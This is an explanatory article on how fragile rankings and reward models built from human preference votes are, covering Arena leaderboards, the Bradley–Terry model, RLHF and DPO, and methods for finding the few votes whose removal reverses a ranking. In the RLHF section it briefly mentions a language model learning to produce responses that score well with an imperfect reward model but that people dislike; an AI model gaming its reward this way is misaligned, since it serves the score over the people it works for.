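# The fragility of conclusions drawn from human preference data

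## What is concluded from human preference data?

Human preference data are records of people comparing AI responses. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one or calls a tie. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) use these judgements to train models to give the kind of answer people pick and to rank finished models. Both uses combine many judgements into a conclusion such as "model A is better than model B". The conclusion is fragile if deleting a handful of those judgements, out of perhaps tens of thousands, would reverse it.

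### From a prompt to a recorded choice

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, follows one example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. In the prompt (the text a user types), a person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, named Jacob Zuma. GPT-4, from OpenAI, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person picked GPT-4's answer.

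That example is one comparison, made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The person who chooses between the responses is called an annotator, and may be a paid worker, an expert or a visitor to a public site. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. Zuma had left office in 2018, so the annotator may well have chosen the preferred answer for its accuracy, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the stored data would look the same if either of those had been the reason.

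On a leaderboard, the record counts as one win for GPT-4 over Flan-T5-XXL, and the wording of the two answers mostly doesn't matter. In training, it counts as a win for one piece of text over another, regardless of which model wrote which.

### Arena and MT-bench

The best-known public leaderboard of this kind started in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026. At that time, it reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. The basic procedure is still the one described in the project's original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count toward the ranking if the visitor could already see the names, and the site draws a new pair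 of models after every vote.

Visitors to Arena normally vote on answers to their own prompts, so each pair of responses typically gets only one vote. Some models also get more votes than others. Under Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, after at least 1,000 votes, and the site may sample new or leading models more often than others. The fitting procedure reweights the votes to compensate. In early September 2026, the top two models on the text leaderboard had 27,189 and 72,099 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

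MT-bench is a much smaller and more controlled source than Arena. It has 80 carefully constructed multi-turn questions, and expert annotators judge the answers instead of the general public, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The MT-bench data in the study it covers contain 3,355 comparisons. The questions are less varied than those the public asks on Arena, but both the questions and the judges were chosen deliberately.

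### The Bradley–Terry model

Counting wins isn't enough to rank models, because some of them face harder opponents than others. The usual remedy is much older than computers. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each item i gets a score s_i, and the chance that i beats j is

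P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A score gap of 1 gives the stronger side about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the data can determine the gaps between scores but not the scores themselves. Setting the scale requires fixing the score of one item, and Chatbot Arena gave Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct a displayed score of 1,114. A score of 1,500 therefore has no meaning on its own. Conclusions depend on the gap between two models' scores, and above all on its sign, which determines which model ranks higher.

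To find the scores, the analyst uses maximum likelihood, which means picking the scores that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Without ties, that amounts to maximising

L(s) = Σ log P(winner beats loser)

where the sum runs over every comparison in the dataset. With only two models the answer is simple: the fitted gap is the logarithm of wins divided by losses, so 60 wins against 40 losses give log(1.5), or about 0.41. With many models there's no such shortcut, but the solution has a tidy property. For each model, the number of wins that the fitted scores predict, given the opponents it faced, equals the number it actually had.

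The models' scores all depend on one another. A vote between models A and C shifts both their scores, and through them the score of every model that has met either one. Many of the votes that determine whether A ranks above B therefore come from matches other than those between A and B, and a search for the votes a ranking depends on has to include those matches too. For this reason, the search in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) can delete matches between any two models.

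The model also makes the strong assumption that if A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fitting the model still produces a ranking when preferences go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though, as Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can reproduce such preferences.

Until December 2023, Arena's operators, then a group called LMSYS, used online Elo, a method from chess that adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the order in which votes arrive affects the result. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once, and reported significantly more stable ratings. Although these ratings fluctuate less from vote to vote, the order at the top could still change if a few well-chosen votes were removed.

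### Ties, and the numbers on the page

The formula above does not account for ties. Huang and colleagues use Chatbot Arena's rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each side. The rule gives every win or loss a weight of 2 and treats a tie as one win plus one loss, each with a weight of 1. Analysts can instead discard ties or use models such as Rao–Kupper and Davidson, which give a tie its own probability.

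The same votes can produce a different top-ranked model depending on how ties are counted. In an invented example, models A and B have each played 100 matches against model C and none against each other. A has 60 wins and 40 losses. B has 14 wins, 6 losses and 80 ties. If ties count as half-wins, A scores 60% and B scores 54%, so A ranks higher. If ties are dropped, A stays at 60% but B has won 14 of 20, or 70%, so B ranks higher.

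Arena's practice is also still changing. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that the site turns into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it ignores these battles when the user skips the vote, so every vote from this source is decisive.

For display, Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings and leaves the predictions alone. Chess ratings use powers of 10 where the formula above uses exp, so a gap of 400 displayed points means odds of ten to one. The gaps at the top are nothing like that. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Seven points is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.04:

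1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) ≈ 0.510

In 1,000 votes between the two, the fitted model would expect roughly 510 for Carbon and 490 for Argon, with ties split evenly.

The 51% also needs qualifying, because the regression behind the displayed scores includes adjustments. People tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points, so in 2024 LMSYS added "style control", a set of extra terms for answer length and formatting that absorb that part of the preference. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two biases it had found in the new chat-session battles. One favoured the answer on the left. The other favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The 51% therefore describes a match between answers of similar style, with these biases removed.

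Next to each model's rank, Arena publishes a rank spread, the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. The top two models in September scored 1507 ±5 and 1505 ±4. These intervals overlap, so the rank spreads don't settle which model is ahead. A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if a new random sample of votes were collected. It doesn't measure fragility, which is how the results would change if the few most influential votes in the existing data were removed.

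### Training on the same comparisons

The other use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. This approach is limited because good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or caution often have no single right answer to copy. People can much more easily say which of two answers is better, so developers collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number representing how much people would like that response.

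The mathematics is the Bradley–Terry likelihood again. Where the leaderboard has s_i, the reward model has r(x, y), a score that it computes from the text of prompt x and response y:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

As Liu and colleagues describe, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network until the preferred responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones. As on the leaderboard, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

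But a leaderboard's parameters are separate scores, one for each model, whereas a reward model uses the same weights to score every response. In the simplest version, where only the last layer is trained, the score is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts (4,096 of them for a model the size of LLaMA 7B). Sharing weights lets the reward model score responses that no annotator has seen. It also means that a comparison about South African presidents can slightly change the score of an answer on an unrelated topic, by an amount that nobody can read directly from the data.

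The last step is to train the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The reward model is imperfect, so without the penalty the language model may learn to produce responses that score well but that people don't like. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, using a fixed reference copy of the model as the baseline. This works because, for the best model under the penalised objective, the reward for a response equals the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the reference's, multiplied by a scale factor, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the constant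 cancels.

Many of these training sets have only one label per pair, so they can't show whether another annotator would have agreed. The standard likelihood also treats all labels as coming from a single shared preference, although annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues stress. It therefore gives an odd label the same weight as an accurate one.

### What can reverse, and by what kind of change

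People draw three kinds of conclusions from human preference data. The narrowest is which of two responses is better. This depends on the labels for that one pair, so if there is only one label, deleting it leaves no conclusion. The second is which of two models is better, which depends on the sign of the difference between their scores. Claims about which model leads a leaderboard, or which models are in its top five, are combinations of these pairwise comparisons. The third is which of two responses a reward model trained on the data scores higher, including for pairs that aren't in its training data.

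These conclusions can disagree with each other. A model can rank above another that beats it head to head if it does better against the other models. A reward model can give the higher score to a response that the annotator rejected if enough other comparisons favor that scoring. So a test showing that one conclusion is robust doesn't establish that the others are.

There are also four ways to disturb the data, each corresponding to a different worry. The simplest is to delete some comparisons, fit the model again and see whether the order holds. A conclusion's removal count is the smallest number of deletions that reverses it. This number can be tiny. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two changed the leader. Votes can be removed without an attacker. Huang and colleagues place their test at the analysis stage, after the votes are in, and leaderboards also drop votes for ordinary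 reasons. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward.

Flipping a comparison keeps it in the dataset but reverses its outcome. This is the natural way to represent a mistaken vote. Tamara Broderick, the senior author of the removal study, raised the possibility with The Decoder that a visitor had clicked the wrong button. Someone can add comparisons by forging votes to raise a model's ranking, but comparisons are also added for legitimate reasons. In May 2026, Arena began including chat-session votes that it had been collecting since March and warned that scores might shift slightly.

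Annotator removal deletes everything one person contributed. Arena has done a version of this since September 2025, with a filter that discards votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. Fifty votes from one person are less independent than fifty votes from fifty strangers, because they share that person's tastes and carelessness and may all lean the same way. Testing the effect of removing an annotator requires a dataset that records who made each comparison, not just the prompt, winner and loser.

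## How many comparisons decide a contest between two options?

Suppose models A and B have been compared 1,000 times, with no ties and no other models involved. A won 510 comparisons and B won 490, the split that a seven-point gap on Arena's leaderboard predicts. Deleting 20 of A's wins leaves the two tied at 490 each, and deleting one more puts B ahead, so the removal count is 21.

In general, call the number of comparisons N and A's share of the wins 1/2 + d. A's lead is then

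N(1/2 + d) − N(1/2 − d) = 2dN

If A wins a share 1/2 + d of N comparisons, deleting 2dN of A's wins produces a tie, and deleting one more reverses the result. No smaller set of deletions can reverse it, because removing one of B's wins only widens A's lead. Ignoring the one extra deletion, the fraction removed is 2d, twice the distance between A's win share and one half.

Flipping takes about half as many changes, because each flip takes a win from A and gives it to B, which closes the lead by two. It therefore takes dN flips to make a tie. In the example, 11 flips put B ahead.

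Ties count as half a win for each side, so deleting one doesn't change the lead. They increase N, which lowers the removal fraction but not the removal count. The arithmetic is the same when a panel of annotators judges two answers to one question, but deleting a comparison then also means deleting an annotator.

### Significance and the removal fraction

The usual way to judge whether A's lead is real is to ask how often luck alone would produce one as large. If people had no preference between A and B, A's win share would vary around one half with a standard error of 1/(2√N). The z-statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed share and one half:

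z = d ÷ 1/(2√N) = 2d√N

By convention a result is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which luck produces about 5% of the time. Since the removal fraction is 2d, dividing both sides by √N gives

removal fraction = z/√N

and the number of deletions that makes a tie is z√N. A barely significant lead in 10,000 comparisons therefore disappears after 196 deletions. In 1,000,000 comparisons it disappears after 1,960, which is a larger number but a tenth of the share.

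| Comparisons | A's win share | z | Deletions that make a tie | Removal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 1.0 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50.98% | 1.96 | 196 | 1.96% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.098% | 1.96 | 1,960 | 0.196% |
| 100,000,000 | 50.098% | 19.6 | 196,000 | 0.196% |

In the first row, a 55% share of 100 votes isn't statistically significant, yet reversing the result would require removing more than a tenth of the votes. In the last row, a 50.098% share of 100 million votes is significant beyond reasonable doubt, but removing about a fifth of one percent of them would reverse it.

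Making a result lose significance takes fewer deletions than reversing it. If A beats B with z = 3 over 10,000 comparisons, A leads by 300 wins. Deleting a little over 100 of A's wins makes the lead no longer significant, and deleting about 490 gives B a significant lead. A finding of "no significant difference" is also fragile in a large dataset. If a million votes split exactly evenly, deleting fewer than 2,000 from one side gives the other a significant lead.

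A small share of the data can also decide a result outside voting. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) reanalysed a study of Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Among roughly 23,700 survey respondents, winning the lottery was associated with better health on all seven measures, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. For most of those measures, removing less than 1% of the sample could produce a significant result in the opposite direction.

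### Random samples and worst cases

If an option wins 5,098 of 10,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 50.0% to 52.0%. That range reflects variation between new random samples, whereas worst-case removal concerns only the votes already collected.

As *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) points out, p-values and confidence intervals assume that the data are independent draws from the population the conclusion is about. Leaderboard votes don't fit this assumption well. Huang and colleagues note that the same visitor, or similar visitors, may vote on several prompts, and that the prompts are whatever those visitors bring. Collecting more votes in the same way narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct these problems.

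Deleting votes at random resembles a confidence interval much more closely. It removes wins from both sides in proportion, so the expected win share doesn't change. With the same lead of 196 in 10,000, deleting 196 votes at random removes about 100 of A's wins and 96 of B's, which cuts the lead by about 4, give or take 14. A tie would require all 196 deleted votes to be wins for A, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁵⁷.

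If someone deletes a random fraction f of the data, the chance of a reversal is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable falls below

−z√((1 − f)/f)

With f = 1/2, that is −z. Deleting a random half of the votes therefore reverses a barely significant result only about one time in 40, although deleting a deliberately chosen 2% of the votes can reverse it when N is 10,000.

Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the comparisons at random, 100 times for each of nine datasets, seven from language-model leaderboards and two from sport. The leader never changed in eight of the datasets. In the ninth, Chatbot Arena's human votes, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials, and in 97% when they deleted only 0.1% of the comparisons.

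Those two percentages, put into the formula above, imply a z of roughly 0.06 or 0.07 for the gap between the top two models. This rough calculation suggests that the reversal by two votes happened in a statistical tie. The arithmetic shows that some significant leads are fragile too, but this reversal isn't an example of one.

### Signal, noise and more data

Broderick and colleagues explain fragility in a way that covers most standard statistical estimates, using three quantities. The signal is how far the estimate has to move before the conclusion changes. The noise measures how widely the data points differ in their influence on the estimate, on a scale where noise divided by √N is the ordinary standard error. The shape depends on how much of the total influence sits in the most influential fraction α of the data. To a first approximation, deleting a fraction α can overturn the conclusion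 exactly when

signal/noise ≤ shape(α)

With two options, each win for A scores +1 and each loss scores −1. The signal is the average score, 2d. The noise is the spread of the scores, which is almost exactly 1 in a close contest without ties. All of A's wins have equal influence, so the shape is about α. The condition becomes 2d ≤ α, which gives the same removal fraction as before.

The ratio of signal to noise equals z/√N, because z is the signal divided by the standard error. A significance test compares that ratio with 1.96/√N, which shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so any real difference, however slight, eventually becomes significant. The test for worst-case removal compares the same ratio with the shape, which for a given α converges to a fixed value above zero. If people prefer A 50.1% of the time, the removal fraction will be about 0.2% after either a million or a billion votes.

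More data do protect against a small, fixed number of bad votes. The removal count in that example rises from about 2,000 to about 2 million, so a few hundred mistaken clicks are not a concern. But if half a percent of the billion votes are unrepresentative, that is 5 million votes, which exceeds the removal count and could still change the result.

They also help to separate real preferences from chance results. Suppose two equally good models are compared in 20 categories of prompt, with 50,000 votes in each. On average, one category will show a "significant" winner by chance. Reporting only that category is p-hacking, the practice of running many tests and publishing only the significant result. Giordano shows in the blog post *Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation and P-hacking* (2021) that such results always become fragile, at any fixed removal fraction, once the dataset is large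 enough. In this example, the lucky winner's removal fraction is about 0.9%. With 5 million votes per category, it would be about 0.09%, while the removal fraction for a real preference would stay the same.

The removal fraction can be small even when the statistical model is correct and the data contain no outliers. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 data points from a correct regression model, and some of the simulated datasets were still fragile because the signal was weak relative to the noise. They conclude that the investigator then has to ask a different question or find different data. Giordano (2022), in a talk on *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, recommends a study with more statistical power, "not just larger N". In a two-option contest the removal fraction is 2d, so raising it requires a larger win share, for example from prompts on which the better model wins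 more often.

Votes between two options are fairly robust compared with other data. At the same ratio of signal to noise, a larger shape makes a conclusion easier to overturn. At α = 1%, the shape is about 0.01 for votes, 0.027 for normally distributed influences and at most 0.0995 for any data. Broderick and colleagues found an extreme case of fragility in a trial of microcredit (small loans for poor households) that covered about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profit was slightly negative and not significant (−4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88). Removing one household made it positive, and removing 15 made it positive and significant.

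A vote with the same z and N would need about 100 deletions to reach a tie. The difference is that a single household can report an enormous profit or loss, while each comparison counts as one win at most. This limit no longer protects the result when one fit scores many models, because some comparisons then change the gap between two scores far more than others do.

### Is it fair to delete only one side's wins?

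No honest process would delete 196 votes that all favour A, because lost records and spam filters remove votes from both sides. Someone free to discard any votes they dislike could overturn many sound results. A critic can add that, with two options, counting the deletions needed to reverse the result only restates the margin of victory.

In a contest between two options, the removal fraction follows directly from the winning margin. If A won 50.98% of the comparisons, the removal fraction is 1.96%. The test gives new information only when there are many models, because the removal count then can't be calculated from the published scores.

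A better answer to the charge of bias is that Broderick and colleagues are concerned with samples that differ, and not at random, from the people or situations the conclusion will be applied to. Some people can't be found or refuse to answer, some answers get lost, and the world changes between the study and the decision. Researchers usually assume that such differences are small and therefore harmless. Worst-case removal tests whether small differences are harmless by finding the most that leaving out a small part of the sample could change the result. It doesn't assume that anyone will actually delete the data. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about language model rankings, which are based on tasks that are not a perfect random sample of those people will bring in future.

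How much a missing group matters depends on how one-sided it is. Suppose that programmers prefer A 70% of the time, and that the leaderboard has programmers among its voters but the company choosing a model has none. Every ten of their votes add four to A's lead (seven wins minus three losses). A lead of 196 therefore depends on them if they cast more than 490 of the 10,000 votes, or 4.9%. In general, if a group prefers A with a share of 1/2 + g, leaving it out produces a tie when it makes up a fraction

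d/g

of the data. The largest possible g is 1/2, for a group that always chooses A, and the formula then gives 2d again.

The worst-case removal fraction, 2d, is therefore a minimum. Leaving out a smaller group can't reverse the result, however strongly its members favour A. A real group will rarely be unanimous, so it will usually have to be several times larger than this minimum to reverse the result, and the votes in the worst-case set may have nothing in common except that A won them. A large removal fraction is thus good evidence that a result will survive the loss of a small group, but a small fraction shows only that a reversal is possible. A result that survives the loss of a group may still change if other people take that group's place. If the company has an equally large group that prefers B 70% of the time in place of the programmers, each replacement moves the lead twice as far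 as a removal would, and 245 votes are enough for a tie.

Sometimes none of this matters. Giordano gives the example of a farmer who needs more than 170 bushels per acre to make a profit and harvests 200. The profit is real even if a few plants produced most of the crop, but the farmer should be more careful about recommending the method to a distant friend. Likewise, a company that wants to know which of two models its users preferred last month can just count their votes. It should be more careful about using those votes to predict which model next year's customers will prefer.

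Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a result that fails the test much as one treats a non-significant result. Failure means that the study hasn't established a preference that would carry over to somewhat different people, but it doesn't show that the preference is false. They don't recommend throwing out such results, since the ordinary inference may be valid for the population that was sampled.

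## How are the most influential comparisons found?

With more than two models, some comparisons affect the gap between models A and B much more than others, so getting a removal count requires finding the comparisons that affect it most.

Testing every possible set of deletions is impractical. The Arena data in which two deletions changed the leader contain 57,477 votes, or about 1.65 billion pairs. At one second per fit, testing every pair would take 52 years. Bradley–Terry scores depend only on which models were compared and the outcome of each vote, so votes with the same models and outcome are interchangeable, which slightly reduces the work. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports 64 models in these data. That allows at most 6,048 kinds of vote (2,016 pairings, each with a win for either side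 or a tie) and about 18 million ways to delete two votes, which would still take seven months to test. For ten deletions, the number of ways can reach 10³¹.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager's Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP) avoids a search over subsets of the data by computing one derivative per data point and sorting the results. Huang and colleagues adapted it to the Bradley–Terry model.

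### Weights instead of subsets

AMIP gives every comparison a weight, where 1 keeps the comparison and 0 deletes it. The fit also works with weights in between, such as 0.99, so the score gap changes smoothly with each weight. A comparison's influence score is the derivative of the gap with respect to its weight. If the score is 0.002, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.99 lowers the gap by about 0.00002. AMIP extrapolates this linear change to a weight of 0, and so estimates that deleting the comparison lowers the gap by 0.002.

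On a straight line, the effects of several deletions add up. If ψ_n is the influence score of comparison n on A's lead over B, then

gap after deleting a set S ≈ gap − Σ ψ_n

where the sum runs over the comparisons in S. This makes the combinatorial problem easy, because the best ten comparisons to delete are just the ten with the largest scores. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the model to all the comparisons and record the gap between A and B.
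2. Compute every comparison's influence score on that gap.
3. Sort the comparisons by score, starting with those that do most to keep A ahead.
4. Go down the list, adding up the scores, until the total exceeds the gap. The number of comparisons used is the estimated removal count.
5. Delete those comparisons, refit, and check whether B now ranks above A.

Huang and colleagues first choose what share of the data to remove, such as 1%, instead of a target. They delete that share of the comparisons from the top of the list and refit the model.

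The method needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but a rank changes in jumps. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) faced this problem in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* when they asked how many cells they would have to remove from a biology experiment to change its ten highest-ranked groups of genes. They had to build a separate heuristic from the influence scores of individual genes. Bradley–Terry rankings are easier to handle because the order of any two models depends only on the difference between their scores, which changes smoothly.

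### The influence score of a comparison

The formula for the score comes from writing the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Each comparison becomes a row x_n with one entry per model: 1 for one of the two contestants, −1 for the other, and 0 for every other model. The outcome y_n is 1 if the contestant marked 1 won and 0 if it lost, and p_n is that contestant's fitted chance of winning. The analyst fixes one model's Bradley–Terry score at zero and leaves out its column.

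At the maximum of the likelihood, the fitted scores satisfy

Σ w_n x_n (y_n − p_n) = 0

With all weights equal to 1, this is the property that each model's predicted wins match its actual wins. Now raise the weight of comparison n by a tiny amount dw. That adds x_n(y_n − p_n)dw to the left side, so the scores have to shift by some ds to bring the sum back to zero. The shift changes each fitted probability p_m by p_m(1 − p_m) times the change in that pair's gap. Summed over all the comparisons, this takes (XᵀVX)ds off the left side, where X stacks all the rows and V is a diagonal matrix with the values p_m(1 − p_m). The two changes must cancel, so

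ds/dw_n = (XᵀVX)⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n)

This gives the effect of comparison n on every model's score at once. Subtracting B's entry from A's gives ψ_n, the comparison's influence score for the gap between A's and B's scores.

The last factor, y_n − p_n, measures how surprising the result was. If a model with a 90% chance of winning wins, the factor is 0.1, and if it loses, the factor is −0.9. The rest of the formula measures how much a match between those two models can change the gap between A and B, given all the other matches.

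To include ties, Arena gives a decisive vote a weight of 2 and counts a tie as one win plus one loss. The surprise factor therefore becomes 2(y_n − p_n) for a decisive vote and 1 − 2p_n for a tie, and the entries of V double. For the 90% favourite, the factor is 0.2 for a win, −0.8 for a tie and −1.8 for a loss, so a tie with a much weaker opponent counts against the favourite, and deleting it helps the favourite.

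In their appendix, Huang and colleagues give the formula with an extra factor of p_n(1 − p_n), which doesn't follow from the derivation and isn't in Oyarhoseini and colleagues' version. Including the factor would matter in practice, because it most shrinks the scores of comparisons between mismatched models, which include the biggest upsets. Huang and colleagues checked each reversal they report by refitting, so those reversals don't depend on the factor.

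### An example with three models

Suppose A has beaten C 900 times and lost 100, B has beaten C 890 times and lost 110, and A and B have never met. With C's score fixed at zero,

s_A = log(900/100) = 2.1972
s_B = log(890/110) = 2.0907

so A leads by 0.1065. To put B ahead, one can delete A's wins over C or B's losses to C.

B's score is the logarithm of its wins minus the logarithm of its losses. Deleting one of its 110 losses raises the score by about 1/110, while deleting one of A's 900 wins lowers A's score by about 1/900. The general formula gives the same numbers. B's fitted chance of beating C is 0.89, so a loss has a surprise factor of −0.89, and XᵀVX for B is 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 97.9. Dividing 0.89 by 97.9 gives 1/110.

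| What is deleted | Effect of one deletion | Linear estimate | Exact number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's losses to C | 1/110 | 12 | 12 |
| A's wins over C | 1/900 | 96 | 91 |

Deleting 12 of B's losses leaves it with a record of 890–98 and a score of 2.2063, just above A's. Deleting 11 leaves B still behind, and no other set of 11 deletions does better, so the removal count is 12 out of 2,000 comparisons, or 0.6%. If A and B had played all 2,000 matches against each other and ended with about the same gap, reversing their order would have taken about 107 deletions.

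The example also provides a check on the extra factor. Multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.0979 makes each of B's losses look about ten times less influential and raises the estimate from 12 to 120, which is more than the 110 losses B has.

The most influential comparisons tend to be upsets. A strong model wins nearly all its matches against weak ones, so each of its few losses makes up a large share of the evidence against it. The two votes that changed the Arena leader were both losses by a leading model to much weaker ones.

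### From two models to a top-k set

A claim about which models make up a leaderboard's top five can be checked one pair at a time. Deleting comparisons changes the top-k set only if a model outside it passes a model inside it, so with M models there are k(M − k) pairs to check. For 64 models, that means 63 pairs for the top spot and 295 for the top five, out of 2,016 pairs in all. The order of models within the top five doesn't matter for this test.

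Huang and colleagues start with the pair of models whose scores are closest and stop at the first reversal that a refit confirms. They sort all the comparisons in the dataset again for each pair, since a vote that supports one model's lead may be irrelevant to another's. They compute the inverse of XᵀVX, the most computationally demanding step, only once because it is the same for every pair.

For one pair, the cost is of the order of

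one fit + N log(αN) + NP² + P³

where N is the number of comparisons, α the fraction to delete and P the number of free scores. Building the matrix takes NP² operations, inverting it P³, and picking out the top of the list N log(αN). With 57,477 comparisons and 63 free scores, NP² is about 228 million, which is little work for a modern computer. Checking both the top spot and the top five on a dataset of about 50,000 comparisons took Huang and colleagues under three minutes on a personal computer with an Apple M1 Pro chip.

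### Refitting

Because the influence scores are approximate, the result is checked with an exact refit that leaves out the chosen comparisons. If B then ranks above A, deleting those comparisons does reverse the ranking, however crude the method that found them. Huang and colleagues ran this check on the set their method returned for the top spot in each of nine datasets, and the leader changed in all nine.

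A successful refit shows that the removal count is no larger than the number deleted and may well be smaller. Huang and colleagues searched the same 109,892 basketball games as Oyarhoseini and colleagues, with no ties to complicate the comparison. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the top team by deleting 24 games, but Huang and colleagues had already done so by deleting 17. On the Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions and Huang and colleagues needed two. The higher numbers alone would have made these rankings look more robust than they are.

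Refitting also protects against a bad estimate of the number of deletions needed. Suppose B has beaten C 97 times and lost 3, while A has beaten C 924 times and lost 10. A leads by 1.05. Each of B's losses has an influence score of 1/3 in size, so the linear estimate is that deleting all three closes only 1.0 of the gap. Closing the remaining 0.05 takes 47 of A's wins, for a total of 50 deletions. In fact, two are enough, because B is already ahead with a record of 97–1. AMIP ranks the right comparisons first here, and its only error comes from adding up their effects. Refitting after each deletion gives the correct answer at the second step.

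If the search finds no small set of comparisons that reverses the ranking, one may still exist. In that case, Huang and colleagues have their procedure return only that the leaderboard "was not found to be" fragile at the chosen level, and they warn that false negatives are possible. They describe MT-bench as robust to deleting 1% of its comparisons, but their search could have missed a set of that size that reverses the ranking.

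Slightly overstating the number of decisive data points does little harm when that number is small. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* points out that someone who would worry about 2 decisive points in 10,000 would also worry about 3. The risk is reporting that a result is robust when the search has failed to find the few points that would overturn it.

A successful refit does not show that anything is wrong with the deleted votes. Every dataset has a most influential set of any given size, and its effect looks large because the search selected the set for its large effect. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) works out how large the maximum influence should be by chance, so an analyst can test whether a particular set's effect is excessive.

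### Why the search misses sets

Most of what researchers know about failed searches comes from linear regression, where they can easily calculate the exact effect of a deletion. In the simplest failure in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, the dataset has 1,000 points scattered around a line with a slope of −1, plus one outlier at x = y = 1,000,000. The outlier pulls the fitted slope to almost +1, and deleting it would bring the slope back to about −1. But AMIP picks a different point, because the fitted line passes so close to the outlier that its residual (the distance between the point and the line) is almost zero, which makes its influence score almost zero too. Calculating the exact effect of deleting each point on its own correctly identifies the outlier.

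That remedy fails if there are ten outliers instead of one. In another of the paper's examples, ten points lie far to the right of the other 1,000 and change the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Deleting any one of them barely changes the slope because the other nine remain, an effect statisticians call masking. Selecting points by either AMIP or the exact one-at-a-time scores gave a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and the slope was still positive after they were deleted.

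Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give a formula for the case of identical copies. It uses leverage, a number h between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a data point pulls the fit toward itself. If a regression contains c copies of a point, each with leverage h, deleting all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, that is 16 times the effect of one deletion, where adding up the individual effects would suggest 4. The paper also proves that the opposite can happen, with two points that are the most influential individually having less effect together than one of them has alone.

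B's losses in the 97–3 example amplify each other in the same way. Deleting one raises B's score by 0.41, but deleting two raises it by 1.10. It is harder to say whether real leaderboards contain sets of votes that AMIP misses altogether. The entries of x_n are only 1, −1 and 0, so no vote can be an outlier like the point at a million. Several votes can still mask each other if they provide most of the connection between two groups of models.

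The usual remedy is to delete the single most influential point, refit, recompute all the scores and repeat. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, a version that uses exact deletion effects was the only method to pass every test, including the ten outliers. It requires a refit for every deletion. Huang and colleagues didn't use it because their quicker search was enough to show that fragile leaderboards exist, which was their aim. The slower method would be more useful for checking a leaderboard in which the quicker search finds no fragility.

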